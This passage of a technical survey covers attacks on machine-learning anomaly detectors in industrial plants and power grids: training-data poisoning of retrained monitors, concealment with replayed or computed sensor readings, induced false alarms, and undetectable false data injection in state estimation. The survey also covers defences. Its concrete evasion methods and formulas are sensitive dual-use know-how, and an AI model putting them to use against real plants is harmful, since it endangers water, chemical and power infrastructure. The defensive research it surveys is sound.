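Kloft and Laskov found that the monitor is no safer if it instead drops the oldest reading or a random one. Dropping the reading closest to the new one does not help much either. When they tested that rule on recorded web requests, with 250 training examples, the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35 percent of that number to get an attack accepted.

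Keeping every reading is safer because the monitor hardly adapts any more, but that defeats the purpose of retraining. If the normal level permanently shifts by 0.08 after a year of one-second readings (31.5 million in total), the mean takes another year to move halfway to the new level, while a mean of the last 100 readings would follow within minutes. A longer fixed memory is a compromise. If the monitor kept the last 30 days of readings, the attacker in the example would have to falsify the sensor for about 90 days, but the monitor would also take weeks to adjust to a genuine change.

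### When the attacker supplies only some of the data

An attacker who supplies only part of the new data faces a limit that no amount of patience overcomes. If a share ν of the readings is false and the rest stay normal, Kloft and Laskov showed that the mean moves on average by at most

ν / (1 − ν) × r

In the tank example, if 5 percent of the readings are false, the center of the monitor's normal range never moves more than about 0.005. To move it by 0.30, the attacker would have to supply at least 75 percent of the readings. The formula for this limit was accurate in a simulation with web traffic. It predicted that one attack would need 15.2 percent of the traffic, and the attack failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent.

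This limit could protect a traffic monitor that learns from a hundred devices when only one is compromised. It does little to protect a monitor of process readings, because a compromised level sensor supplies all the readings for its tank. The formula also assumes that the monitor keeps accepting normal readings. Once the mean moves by more than 0.10, a true level of 0.50 falls outside the accepted range, so the monitor raises an alarm and excludes that reading from the training data.

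### Retraining an autoencoder on false tank levels

An attacker can also mislead an autoencoder, even though it has no single mean to shift. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested this on SWaT data in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Their attacker controls one sensor, whose false values reach both the controller and the monitor. The attacker cannot reach the network behind the controller, but they generously assume that the attacker knows the monitor's weights and retraining schedule. Only readings that raised no alarm go into retraining.

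The attacker looks for a series of false readings that will minimize the monitor's error on one planned attack after retraining. None of these readings may raise an alarm, and the retrained monitor must not raise alarms on normal data, since a burst of false alarms could lead operators to investigate the monitor.

The researchers chose seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level to make the tank overflow or run dry. The table gives results for the more successful of their two search methods. Each "sample" is a stretch of false readings lasting at least one cycle of the process. Window lengths are in records.

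| SWaT attack | False level | Threshold | Samples needed, window of 2 | Samples needed, window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stage 1 tank, rising slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Stage 3 tank, suddenly too high | 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | Stage 3 tank, falling slowly | 0.1 | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | Stage 4 tank, suddenly too low | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | Stage 3 tank, suddenly too high | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Stage 1 tank, suddenly too high | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
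| 36 | Stage 1 tank, suddenly too low | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |

With a window of two records, the attacker could hide all seven attacks. Longer windows made this harder, and the attacker failed to hide attack 16 at every window length from 10 upwards. With the other search method, the attacker hid only four of the seven attacks at a window of 30. Longer windows weakened ordinary detection only slightly. The average F1 over all the attacks in the dataset fell from 0.846 with single records to 0.824 with windows of 40.

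The threshold mattered at least as much. At 0.2, the two slow attacks needed only one or two samples whatever the window, so Kravchik and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for those two and attack 31. Each sensor's normal readings span 1.0 on their scale, so a threshold of 0.2 tolerates an error of a fifth of that range, or 120 mm for a tank that varies by 600 mm. They found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT, so the monitor in the main results was four times as tolerant as it had to be. In attack 7, the attacker needed more samples as the threshold was tightened, and failed once it fell below a certain value. However, a plant whose readings drift might not be able to keep such a tight threshold for long.

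Running two autoencoders with different window lengths and letting either one raise an alarm also made poisoning harder. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 samples to mislead a model with a window of 2 and 5 samples for a window of 22, but 62 to mislead both at once.

The SWaT results come from recorded data, so they don't show how the plant would react to the false readings. The recording does not include the true tank levels during the attacks, so the researchers recreated each attack by altering normal data. Each model also covered only three or four signals.

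### Conflicting results on the same attacks

A year earlier, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that autoencoder detectors "cannot easily be manipulated". The autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks tested. Weakened versions of four attacks did go undetected, but one of these needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

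The later study contradicts this most clearly on attack 33. In 2020, a model of the stage 1 tank's level, inflow, valve and pump resisted even a much weaker version of the attack, but in 2021 a model of the same four signals accepted a far larger change after two samples. The set-ups differ in several ways, and the size of the original attacks is one likely reason for the different results. Some falsified levels in 2020 reached 1.8 on a scale where the normal maximum was 1, far beyond anything in the training data. The attacks recreated in 2021 changed a level by no more than the width of its normal range.

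The 2020 result is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder is safe to retrain automatically. It does suggest that extreme false values are harder to hide than moderate ones, and the results for artificial signals in both studies confirm this.

### A plant that reacts to the poisoning

False readings also change the process if the controller acts on them. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends the tests to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Its controllers respond to every false reading, which changes other sensors' readings and can set off the monitor. The poisoning can also shut the plant down before the real attack begins.

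The researchers had to train two more models for the attacker, one to predict how the other sensors would respond and one to predict a shutdown. With these, all four planned attacks succeeded, after 11, 5, 4 and 4 samples. Three of the attacks caused no alerts, whereas without poisoning they caused between 73 and 276. The other attack still caused 71 alerts, but only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

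An attacker on a real plant would find this much harder, because they would need a simulation of the target as good as the one the researchers could run thousands of times. The study also tested its two search methods on recorded data from BATADAL and WADI, and at least one of them succeeded at every window length tried.

Poisoning is also harder for an attacker who doesn't know the monitor's design. False readings prepared for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of neural network. They lowered that network's error on the attack by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. Keeping the design secret therefore helps, but the failed attempts might have succeeded against a looser threshold.

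### Newer research

Few studies have followed this up for industrial plants. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues noted that this field has much less direct research on corrupted training data than on attacks on live readings. The only studies of online retraining they discuss are by Kravchik's group.

*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes the same danger in greenhouses. The monitor, an autoencoder, retrains regularly because plants grow and heating changes with the seasons. An attacker could add small false changes to the data over several weeks until the monitor accepts a harmful rise in humidity. The real changes would help hide the false ones, as they could in any facility with strong seasonal changes.

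The same dilemma arises in monitoring ordinary computers. According to *METANOIA* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for them, changes in users' normal behaviour can cause an unacceptable number of false alarms, but simply updating the model as new data arrives weakens its ability to detect attacks.

Some systems use a separate program to detect drift and decide when to retrain, and attackers can target that program too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. Testing only the monitor would therefore not show whether an attacker could trigger or prevent retraining.

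### Holding back new data

One safeguard is to store new readings for a while before the monitor learns from them. Kloft and Laskov suggest a delay, such as 24 hours, which gives enough data to estimate how many false alarms the updated monitor would raise. A longer delay also gives staff time to discover an intruder and discard the readings from that period.

If nobody discovers the intruder, a 30-day delay only postpones the effect of the poisoning. The delay also slows the monitor's adjustment to genuine changes. If a new pump makes the monitor flag 2 percent of normal readings, a plant that logs once a second would collect about 52,000 false flags in 30 days. Engineers could shorten the delay for changes they have confirmed.

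They also need to check the stored readings by some means other than an anomaly score. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows why, although the attack it describes targets a controller rather than a monitor. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading is from the average after allowing for how the signals usually vary together. The attack altered the data without changing its anomaly score, but a controller designed from the altered data could make a process unstable.

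### Comparing with a frozen model

Engineers can also train a reference model on readings they have verified and never update it. In the tank example, they could stop automatic updates whenever the mean is more than 0.05 from its original value. The monitor would then never accept a level above 0.65, however slowly the attacker changed the readings, so the false level of 0.90 would always raise an alarm.

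An autoencoder has too many internal weights for such a simple limit. The plant can instead run the old and new versions side by side and investigate when only the old one raises an alarm. Kravchik and colleagues' test with two windows suggests that a second model makes poisoning harder, although both models in that test were retrained.

The reference model goes out of date like any other model. If operators raise the tank's normal level to 0.70, the limited monitor in the example will flag every normal reading until an engineer approves a new reference. The engineer cannot tell from the two models' disagreement alone whether the cause is a genuine change or an attack. The more often the plant changes, the more often the reference must be replaced, and each replacement is another chance for false data to get in.

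### Testing every new version on known attacks

Before deploying a new version, engineers can check that it still detects a fixed set of recorded attacks. The check also guards against accidental forgetting. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a traffic classifier on new kinds of attack in four stages. When each stage used only the new data, final accuracy was 0.5 percent. Mixing in stored examples of older traffic raised it to 99.9 percent.

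The loss is sometimes smaller. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.695 on old and new web attacks combined after retraining on only the new data, and 0.811 after retraining on both old and new data.

Testing a retrained monitor on normal data alone would not be enough, because the attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' studies avoids causing false alarms. The test should also record each attack's score, not just whether the monitor detected it. For example, if the detection threshold is 0.20 and the score for a false tank level falls from 0.40 to 0.33 to 0.27 over three versions of the monitor, all three detect the attack but the fourth might not.

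An attacker can still train the monitor to miss an attack that is not in the test set. A backdoor would also pass the test. When Ariffin and colleagues planted one in the stored examples, overall accuracy stayed above 97 percent, but the monitor missed 95 to 100 percent of attacks containing the trigger. They also found that reversing the labels on just 1 percent of the stored examples reduced accuracy to 0.5 percent. Any stored data used to train or test the monitor therefore needs protection from anyone who can write to the historian.

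Plant changes also make the set of test attacks obsolete. A low tank level that once caused alarms may become normal, as it did on SWaT. A retrained monitor that accepts this level has not necessarily become worse at detecting attacks, so engineers have to revise the test or they will reject good updates. They may need to simulate the attacks again for the changed plant.

### Human approval and rollback

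An engineer cannot examine 86,400 readings a day, and false readings that change slowly would look ordinary anyway. Looking for the cause of a change is more practical. If the monitor has learned that a valve now opens more slowly, someone can time the valve or check the maintenance log for a repair. Readings that reflect a change nobody can explain should stay out of the training data.

This takes skilled staff, whom small utilities may not have. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, calls periodic labelling by experts effective but "costly and time-consuming". A classifier could label its own new data instead. *ADAPT* (2025) uses this approach for malware, but describes defending it against targeted poisoning as an open problem. Slow approval also leaves the monitor out of date after a genuine change, and operators who get false alarms for weeks may start to ignore the monitor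 or approve updates without much thought.

If a bad update gets through, the plant can restore an earlier version of the monitor. Kloft and Laskov propose doing this automatically when the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit, and pausing further updates for a time. In their web-traffic tests, the monitor normally flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and they set the limit at 0.5 percent. A monitor checking one reading per second would reach that limit at about 432 false alarms a day.

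The rule works if normal data keeps arriving, because a monitor that has moved towards the attack starts to reject normal data. It may fail if a compromised level sensor sends no true readings until the attack is over. A new pump may also push false alarms above the limit, and going back to an older model would then cause even more of them. Operators would have to switch the rule off while engineers retrain the monitor on confirmed data.

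A rollback also requires a version of the monitor saved before the poisoning began. If an attacker has been changing readings for 90 days and the plant keeps only 30 days of old versions, every saved version is suspect. The plant must remove the false readings from the training archive as well, or the monitor will learn from them again at the next retraining.

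## Falsifying live readings to hide an attack or cause false alarms

An attacker can deceive a monitor without changing its training data, threshold or model. In the earlier tank example, no alarm goes off if the attacker keeps sending the monitor a level of 0.50 while the tank drains to 0.20. This is a concealment attack, and it works even if engineers trained the monitor on perfect data, because the model can evaluate only the readings it receives.

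### The conditions for hiding an attack

Most attacks are harder to hide than this one because they disturb several readings at once. Suppose the attacker drains the tank by shutting the inlet valve, which cuts the true inflow from 0.60 to 0. A false level of 0.50 hides the draining, but if the autoencoder still rebuilds the inflow as 0.58, the score is about 0.11. The attacker must either falsify the inflow too or find a false level that fits an inflow of 0.

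Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, stated the problem formally. Let x₁ to xₙ be the readings during the attack, δ₁ to δₙ the attacker's changes to them, and y₁ to yₙ the values that the autoencoder rebuilds from the changed readings. If T is the threshold, the attacker needs

[(x₁ + δ₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ + δₙ − yₙ)²] / n ≤ T

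under three restrictions:

- δ is 0 for every reading that the attacker does not control.
- The false values fit the other readings and follow plausibly from the values just before them.
- Each false value is ready before the next record is due.

Each value the autoencoder rebuilds depends on all the inputs, so changing one reading also changes the errors of the others. Averaging the errors over many sensors lets an attacker falsify a single reading by more without raising an alarm. With a threshold of 0.002 and 82 sensors, one reading could be wrong by 40 percent of its range if the autoencoder rebuilt all the others perfectly.

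### Replayed and computed readings

Erba and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker against an autoencoder on BATADAL and WADI data. All three falsify readings on their way to the SCADA software, so the controllers still have the true values. The first replays readings from the same time on an earlier day. The second knows the model and its threshold, and can check false values against them. The third knows only the general type of detector the plant uses, but has recorded normal readings and trained a separate neural network to make abnormal readings look normal.

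The table shows the detector's recall on the attack readings. Where the attacker controls only some sensors, the researchers assumed a favourable choice of sensors for each attack.

| Readings the attacker controls | Replay | Attacker who knows the model | Attacker with normal recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BATADAL, 4 of 43 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
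| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI, none | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| WADI, 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Replaying every reading hid the attacks almost completely and required no knowledge of the detector, but replaying only some often made the attacks easier to detect. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95 percent of the readings. That conclusion fits the results on BATADAL better than those on WADI, where replaying just four readings reduced recall. Even on BATADAL, replaying all the readings from a single controller reduced recall to 0.36, possibly because readings from one site depend mostly on each other.

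Partial replay fails and computed readings succeed because sensor readings are related to one another. In the example of the shut valve, yesterday's level of 0.50 was recorded with the valve open, so replaying it does not fit today's inflow of 0. A false level near the top of the tank might fit, because the controller normally shuts the valve when the tank is full. An attacker who knows this relation can use it to choose which value to send. Replaying more sensors creates more mismatches with the true readings, until so few true readings are left that the mismatches disappear.

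Even with only a tenth of WADI's normal records, the attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced recall to an average of 0.24. However, those records were a random sample from the whole two weeks, so a day or two of continuous eavesdropping might be less useful.

This attacker took about 5 milliseconds to compute the false values for each WADI record. The attacker who knew the model took 0.6 seconds on average, and the time varied enough that some values would probably have missed the one-second deadline.

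### How few sensors are enough

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, tried to hide each SWaT attack completely while falsifying as few sensors' readings as possible. Their detector was an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs, which predicted each sensor's next value and added up the errors over ten seconds. They assumed the attacker knew the detector and how the plant would behave, but not the random noise in the sensors.

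| | Flow and level sensors only | Pumps and valves included |
|---|---|---|
| Readings monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that the attacker could hide | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of readings falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |

In one attack on a tank, falsifying the level reading from one sensor removed alarms on four sensors, because the LSTM's predictions for the other three partly depended on that reading. Attacks that disturbed more sensors were harder to hide. When the detector monitored only flow and level sensors, the attacker had to falsify an average of 5.63 readings to hide attacks that had caused alarms on at least six sensors, and 1.4 to hide the others. Replay again did much worse: it needed an average of 10.26 readings when the detector also monitored pumps and valves, and hid only two attacks when it did not.

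These attackers could send the monitor one value and the controller another. Zizzo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai, whose attacker had to use the same false data to deceive the monitor and carry out the physical attack. Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack, even for an attacker who knew the monitor and the plant's future readings. Their result is evidence for connecting a monitor to the same signals the controller uses, although it comes from one type of detector.

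### Other detectors and a live testbed

False readings prepared for one detector often work on another. In Erba and colleagues' study, the attacker who had recordings of normal operation also deceived two BATADAL detectors with different designs. With control of all the readings, the attacker reduced an LSTM's recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and that of a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the data, from 0.67 to 0.18. With control of four readings, the attacker reduced recall to 0.38 for the LSTM and 0.50 for the convolutional network. This makes sense because all three networks had learned the same plant's normal behaviour, and so had the attacker.

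Keeping a monitor's design secret therefore protects it less against concealment than it did against poisoning in Kravchik and colleagues' tests. In those tests, poisoned readings prepared for an autoencoder failed every time on a different neural network.

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the WADI testbed. In seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes. They then repeated five manipulations from the WADI dataset, lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five when they were not concealed, and none when either kind of computed reading replaced the true ones. The test shows that false readings can be computed fast enough for a running plant. It is weaker evidence of what a limited attacker could do, because the researchers changed all the readings and simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network.

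### Constant values and random noise

In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested whether an attacker needs computed readings. They replaced sensor values with each sensor's average, with random noise or with old readings. The table gives recall for four detectors when the attacker controls every reading the detectors use.

| What the detector checks | No concealment | Constant values | Replay |
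|---|---|---|---|
| One SWaT level sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules linking BATADAL readings | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| One BATADAL pressure, predicted from its own past | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Three simulated SWaT readings, each paired with its value 100 time steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The second detector had learned rules about events, such as how a level should respond when a pump starts. When every reading was constant, there were no events, so none of the rules applied. Holding only four of the 43 readings constant reduced its recall to about 0.01.

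The fourth detector resisted constant values and noise because it checks relations both between sensors and over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either kind of check, constant values reduced its recall to 0. Replaying two of its three readings reduced recall only to 0.77, but replaying all three hid every attack.

The comparison is uneven because the fourth detector had simulated data and only three sensors. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the others, and could not reproduce the published SWaT and WADI results for one of them. Still, it is worrying that such crude values worked. A person looking at the trends would notice the flat lines, and a simple check for missing sensor noise would detect them.

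*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) examined six detectors and found, for each one, at least one simple way to falsify readings that worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) found that an attacker who knows the detector can also evade many types that are not neural networks.

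### Newer work on blind spots

In October 2026, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues showed in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* that an ordinary test of an anomaly detector is a poor guide to how well it catches concealed attacks. They used data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Separate models use this data to predict the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator, and an anomaly detector checks the data those models receive. The detector flagged 82.8 percent of random errors in single channels.

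They then examined combinations of one to four channels that an attacker might control. In 64.7 percent of cases, each pairing one prediction with one combination of channels, a small coordinated change would alter the prediction and leave the detector's output almost unchanged. Similarly, if a simpler monitor checked only that inflow minus outflow matched the change in a tank's level, an attacker could raise both flow readings by the same amount and pass the check.

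The number of independent checks made a large difference. The detector used eight. With four or fewer, at least 98.9 percent of the pairs had a blind spot, and with the full set of 85 there were none. But a detector without an exact blind spot can still respond very weakly to some changes. To find these weaknesses, Chebolu and colleagues calculate the smallest change in the detector's output per unit of harm to the prediction:

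margin = minimum of (change in detector output / change in prediction)

A margin of 0 means a blind spot. The calculation applies to small changes, so a low margin does not prove that a large attack would succeed, and is more useful for deciding what to test first. When the researchers checked ten cases in order of margin, they found four successful attacks (the median over five splits of the data), compared with none in random order. They also found four with a simpler ranking, based on how strongly the readings affect the prediction.

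Other recent attacks are less direct. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) studies detectors that represent related sensors as a network. On SWaT data, its attacker makes limited changes to readings from neighbouring sensors to influence the detector's result for the target sensor, so protecting only the most important sensor may not be enough. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on network-traffic monitors that changes when messages arrive but not the values they carry, so checking that the values are genuine would not reveal it.

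### How much harm an undetected attacker can do

An attacker who controls only some of the readings has to keep the false ones close to what the monitor expects, which limits the damage. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring that limit. They assumed an attacker who knows the model and threshold and never triggers an alarm, so recall is 0 by definition. They compared detectors by how far this attacker can push the process per unit of time when each detector has the same average time between false alarms.

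Fixed limits on each reading do little against falsified data. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that the attacker can report a value within the limits whatever the process is doing. A detector that predicts the next reading restricts the attacker more, especially if it adds up its prediction errors over time.

Let r be the difference between a reading and its prediction. A single-reading test raises an alarm if r is larger than a threshold T₁. A cumulative test keeps a running total S and updates it with each reading:

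new S = max(0, old S + |r| − b)

The allowance b is slightly larger than the usual error, so S stays near 0 in normal operation. An alarm goes off when S exceeds T₂. If the detector predicts each reading from the previous one, false readings can gradually move away from the truth. After N readings, the greatest undetected difference is

N × T₁ for the single-reading test, and T₂ + N × b for the cumulative test.

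For example, a tank's level rises 1 mm per second from 500 mm. The controller shuts the inlet when the reported level reaches 800 mm, and the tank overflows at 1,100 mm. With a single-reading threshold of 1 mm, the attacker can keep reporting 500 mm without raising an alarm, and the tank overflows after ten minutes. With a cumulative threshold of 10 mm and an allowance of 0.1 mm, the reported level has to keep rising at almost the true rate to avoid an alarm. It reaches 800 mm after about 344 seconds, when the true level is 844 mm, and the controller shuts the inlet.

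Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern on a tank in the SWaT testbed, with the same shut-off and overflow levels. The single-reading test prevented a spill only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, which they considered tolerable. That rate is about 1,500 times what Ahmed and colleagues would accept for a city's water or power. A plant could reduce false alarms by raising the cumulative threshold, T₂. The attacker would gain only a little, because T₂ counts once while b counts at every reading. In the example, a threshold of 100 mm would still stop the inflow at about 944 mm.

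For some attacks, the limit only delays the damage. When the attacker falsified the pH reading on the testbed, no model could indefinitely keep the water above pH 5, the level below which acid damages filters and pipes. The best model delayed the drop below pH 5 for more than five minutes, compared with less than three for a simpler one. That delay is enough only if someone has another reason to check the water in that time.

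Using data from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers, Urbina and colleagues found that a model of two closely related signals limited undetected attacks more than a model of one, provided the attacker had falsified only one of the two signals. If the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, the model imposes no limit, because the false readings can match its predictions exactly.

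The limit also depends on how well the model predicts a real plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on disturbances designed to imitate an attacker, allowing false alarms on 0.1 percent of normal data. On a simulated chemical process, the classical methods fully detected six of seven disturbances. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection rates were lower and uneven, and neural networks had the lowest rates. A limit calculated in a simulator is therefore probably too optimistic.

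Operators can also get a warning before they know whether an attack is happening. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) calculate whether a stealthy attack is currently feasible and how close the process is to an unsafe state. In a simulated chemical plant, this gave warnings well before such an attack could have caused damage. These warnings will sometimes appear when nothing is wrong, so they are better suited to prompting a manual check than a shutdown.

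### Deliberate false alarms

Causing a false alarm is easier than hiding an attack. False readings that hide an attack have to fit all the other readings, but a single reading that is far enough off can set off an alarm. In the tank example, reporting a level of 0.20 when the true level is 0.50 is enough. The partial replay that fails to hide an attack could also be used to cause a false alarm.

If the attacker does this every night for two weeks, operators will investigate 14 alarms and find nothing wrong in the plant. They may start to ignore the monitor, or engineers may raise its threshold, which would make a later attack easier to hide. If the monitor is retrained under Kloft and Laskov's rule, it goes back to an earlier version when its false-alarm rate passes a limit, so an attacker could also use false alarms to keep an outdated model in service.

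Deliberate false alarms could plausibly affect operators' trust, but there is little direct evidence of how operators respond to them. A related experiment in *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) suggests that false information can prompt harmful actions. The attacker made the operator's display show what looked like ordinary faults, and the operator responded with manual actions that led to blackouts and possible equipment damage. The paper argues that anomaly detection could not have caught the false messages because their sizes, timing and values were legitimate. It describes cryptographic protection of the link as the only real countermeasure, but says detectors are still useful because they rule out simpler attacks.

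The risk is greater if an alarm automatically stops the process, because then anyone who can falsify one sensor can shut down the plant. Urbina and colleagues recommend judging an automatic response by what happens when the alarm is false. Alvaro Cardenas, one of those colleagues, had earlier worked with a different group to study a controller that responds to an alarm by ignoring its sensors and estimating the state of the process from its own commands. They checked that switching to this mode by mistake would never make the process unsafe. A water plant could apply the same test to an automatic shutdown by checking how long its storage tanks can supply the town.

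Waiting for a discrepancy to last before raising an alarm, as Raman and colleagues did, filters out brief noise, but an attacker can still cause a false alarm by holding the false value for longer. Investigating the cause of every false alarm helps more. If the monitor reported a level of 0.20 and a worker finds the tank half full, operators should check the sensor and its connection before raising the threshold.

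### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled falsified examples to the training data, so the model learns to recognise them. Erba and colleagues argue that this method does not apply to anomaly detectors, which train only on normal data. Engineers could instead stage attacks, conceal them and train a classifier on the results. But the classifiers Kus and colleagues tested missed most attacks in many of the categories withheld from training, and a classifier could also miss attacks concealed in a new way.

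Attackers can also adapt their tactics to avoid detection. *Baiting AI* (2026) describes an attacking program trained to choose actions that resemble normal variation and to time them for when detectors are least likely to flag them. It evaded several types of neural network, and the defending model was slow to adjust to its changing tactics.

Training cannot teach a model to detect full replay if it judges only the values. The replayed readings are normal readings, so the model would have to classify the same data as normal on one day and as an attack on another. Detecting replay requires something the attacker has not recorded, such as an independent measurement or proof of when the reading was made.

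### Ensembles and randomised monitoring

An ensemble runs several detectors and raises an alarm if any of them does. The closest evidence that this helps comes from Zizzo and colleagues, who retrained their LSTM with the same design and data and tested the old false readings on the new copy. With flow and level sensors only, 18 of the 23 concealed attacks stayed hidden. With pumps and valves included, 15 of 27 did. Adding the second copy would therefore have caught 5 attacks in the first case and 12 in the second, if the attacker had prepared only for the original.

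Detectors that check different things should make a better ensemble than copies of one design. In Erba and Tippenhauer's tests, random noise did little against the rules linking BATADAL readings, while constant values defeated them. An attacker facing two detectors that check different things would have to evade both. Adding detectors also adds false alarms. Three detectors that each raise one every six months, at different times, would together raise one every two months.

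Randomised monitoring changes the model, threshold or choice of sensors unpredictably, so the attacker cannot prepare for a particular configuration. Choosing at random between two copies of Zizzo and colleagues' LSTM would have caught about 6 of the 27 attacks on average, half as many as running both. Random choice would make sense mainly if the plant lacked the computing power to run both copies or could not tolerate the extra false alarms. Chebolu and colleagues' results also suggest that keeping the exact model secret gives only partial protection, since attacks prepared on imitation models kept between about 37 and 100 percent of their effect.

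A random threshold works best against long attacks. If engineers pick a new threshold at random each day between 0.001 and 0.002, an attacker who keeps the score at 0.0015 has a 50 percent chance of causing an alarm each day and a 3 percent chance of staying hidden for five days. An attacker who keeps the score below 0.001 will never cause an alarm, but can do only the harm possible at that level.

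## False data in power-grid state estimation

False readings are easiest to hide when they are consistent with one another, and on a power grid, known equations determine which readings are consistent. Control centres use these equations to work out what the grid is doing, a calculation called state estimation, and to reject faulty readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that false readings of a certain form always pass this check. Researchers have since tried to detect such readings with machine learning, but the proof also limits what a learned detector can find.

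### How a control centre estimates the state of the grid

The state of a grid is the set of voltages at its buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Operators use it to judge, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a generator. Meters mostly measure other quantities, such as the power flowing through a line, so software infers the state from these measurements.

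The simplest version, the DC model, considers only voltage angles, meaning how far the alternating voltage at each bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The readings are then a linear function of the state plus noise:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, x the n unknown angles and e the measurement errors. The matrix H depends on the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so usually no state fits every noisy reading exactly. The software picks the state with the smallest sum of squared errors, giving accurate meters more weight:

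x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 divided by the variance of each meter's error. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and the readings implied by the estimated state. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software flags the data as containing bad readings. A common remedy is to remove the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected error, then estimate the state again.

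Suppose two parallel lines connect two substations, and the only unknown is the angle between them. In suitable units, the flow on one line equals that angle, and meters at its two ends record it with opposite signs. The other line carries twice as much and has one meter. This gives H = (1, −1, 2). If the true state is 0.5 and there is no noise, the meters read (0.5, −0.5, 1.0). With equally accurate meters, the estimate is

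x̂ = (z₁ − z₂ + 2z₃) / 6 = (0.5 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 6 = 0.5

The table shows what happens when an attacker changes one reading or all three.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (0.5, −0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First changed: (0.6, −0.5, 1.0) | 0.517 | (0.083, 0.017, −0.033) | 0.091 |
| All changed: (0.6, −0.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, changing only the first reading raises an alarm. The software removes that reading and recovers the true state from the other two. Changing all three makes the estimate 20 percent too high, but no threshold would detect the error.

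### Why consistent changes leave no trace

In the last row, the attacker added (0.1, −0.1, 0.2) to the readings, which is H times 0.1. Liu, Ning and Reiter's proof covers any false vector a = Hc, where c is the error that the attacker wants in the estimate. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before the attack, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. The false readings correspond to a possible state of the grid rather than its actual state.

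Real readings are noisy, so the test has to tolerate small inconsistencies. Liu, Ning and Reiter found that an attacker who cannot make the false readings fully consistent can still use this tolerance to introduce some error, especially on large grids.

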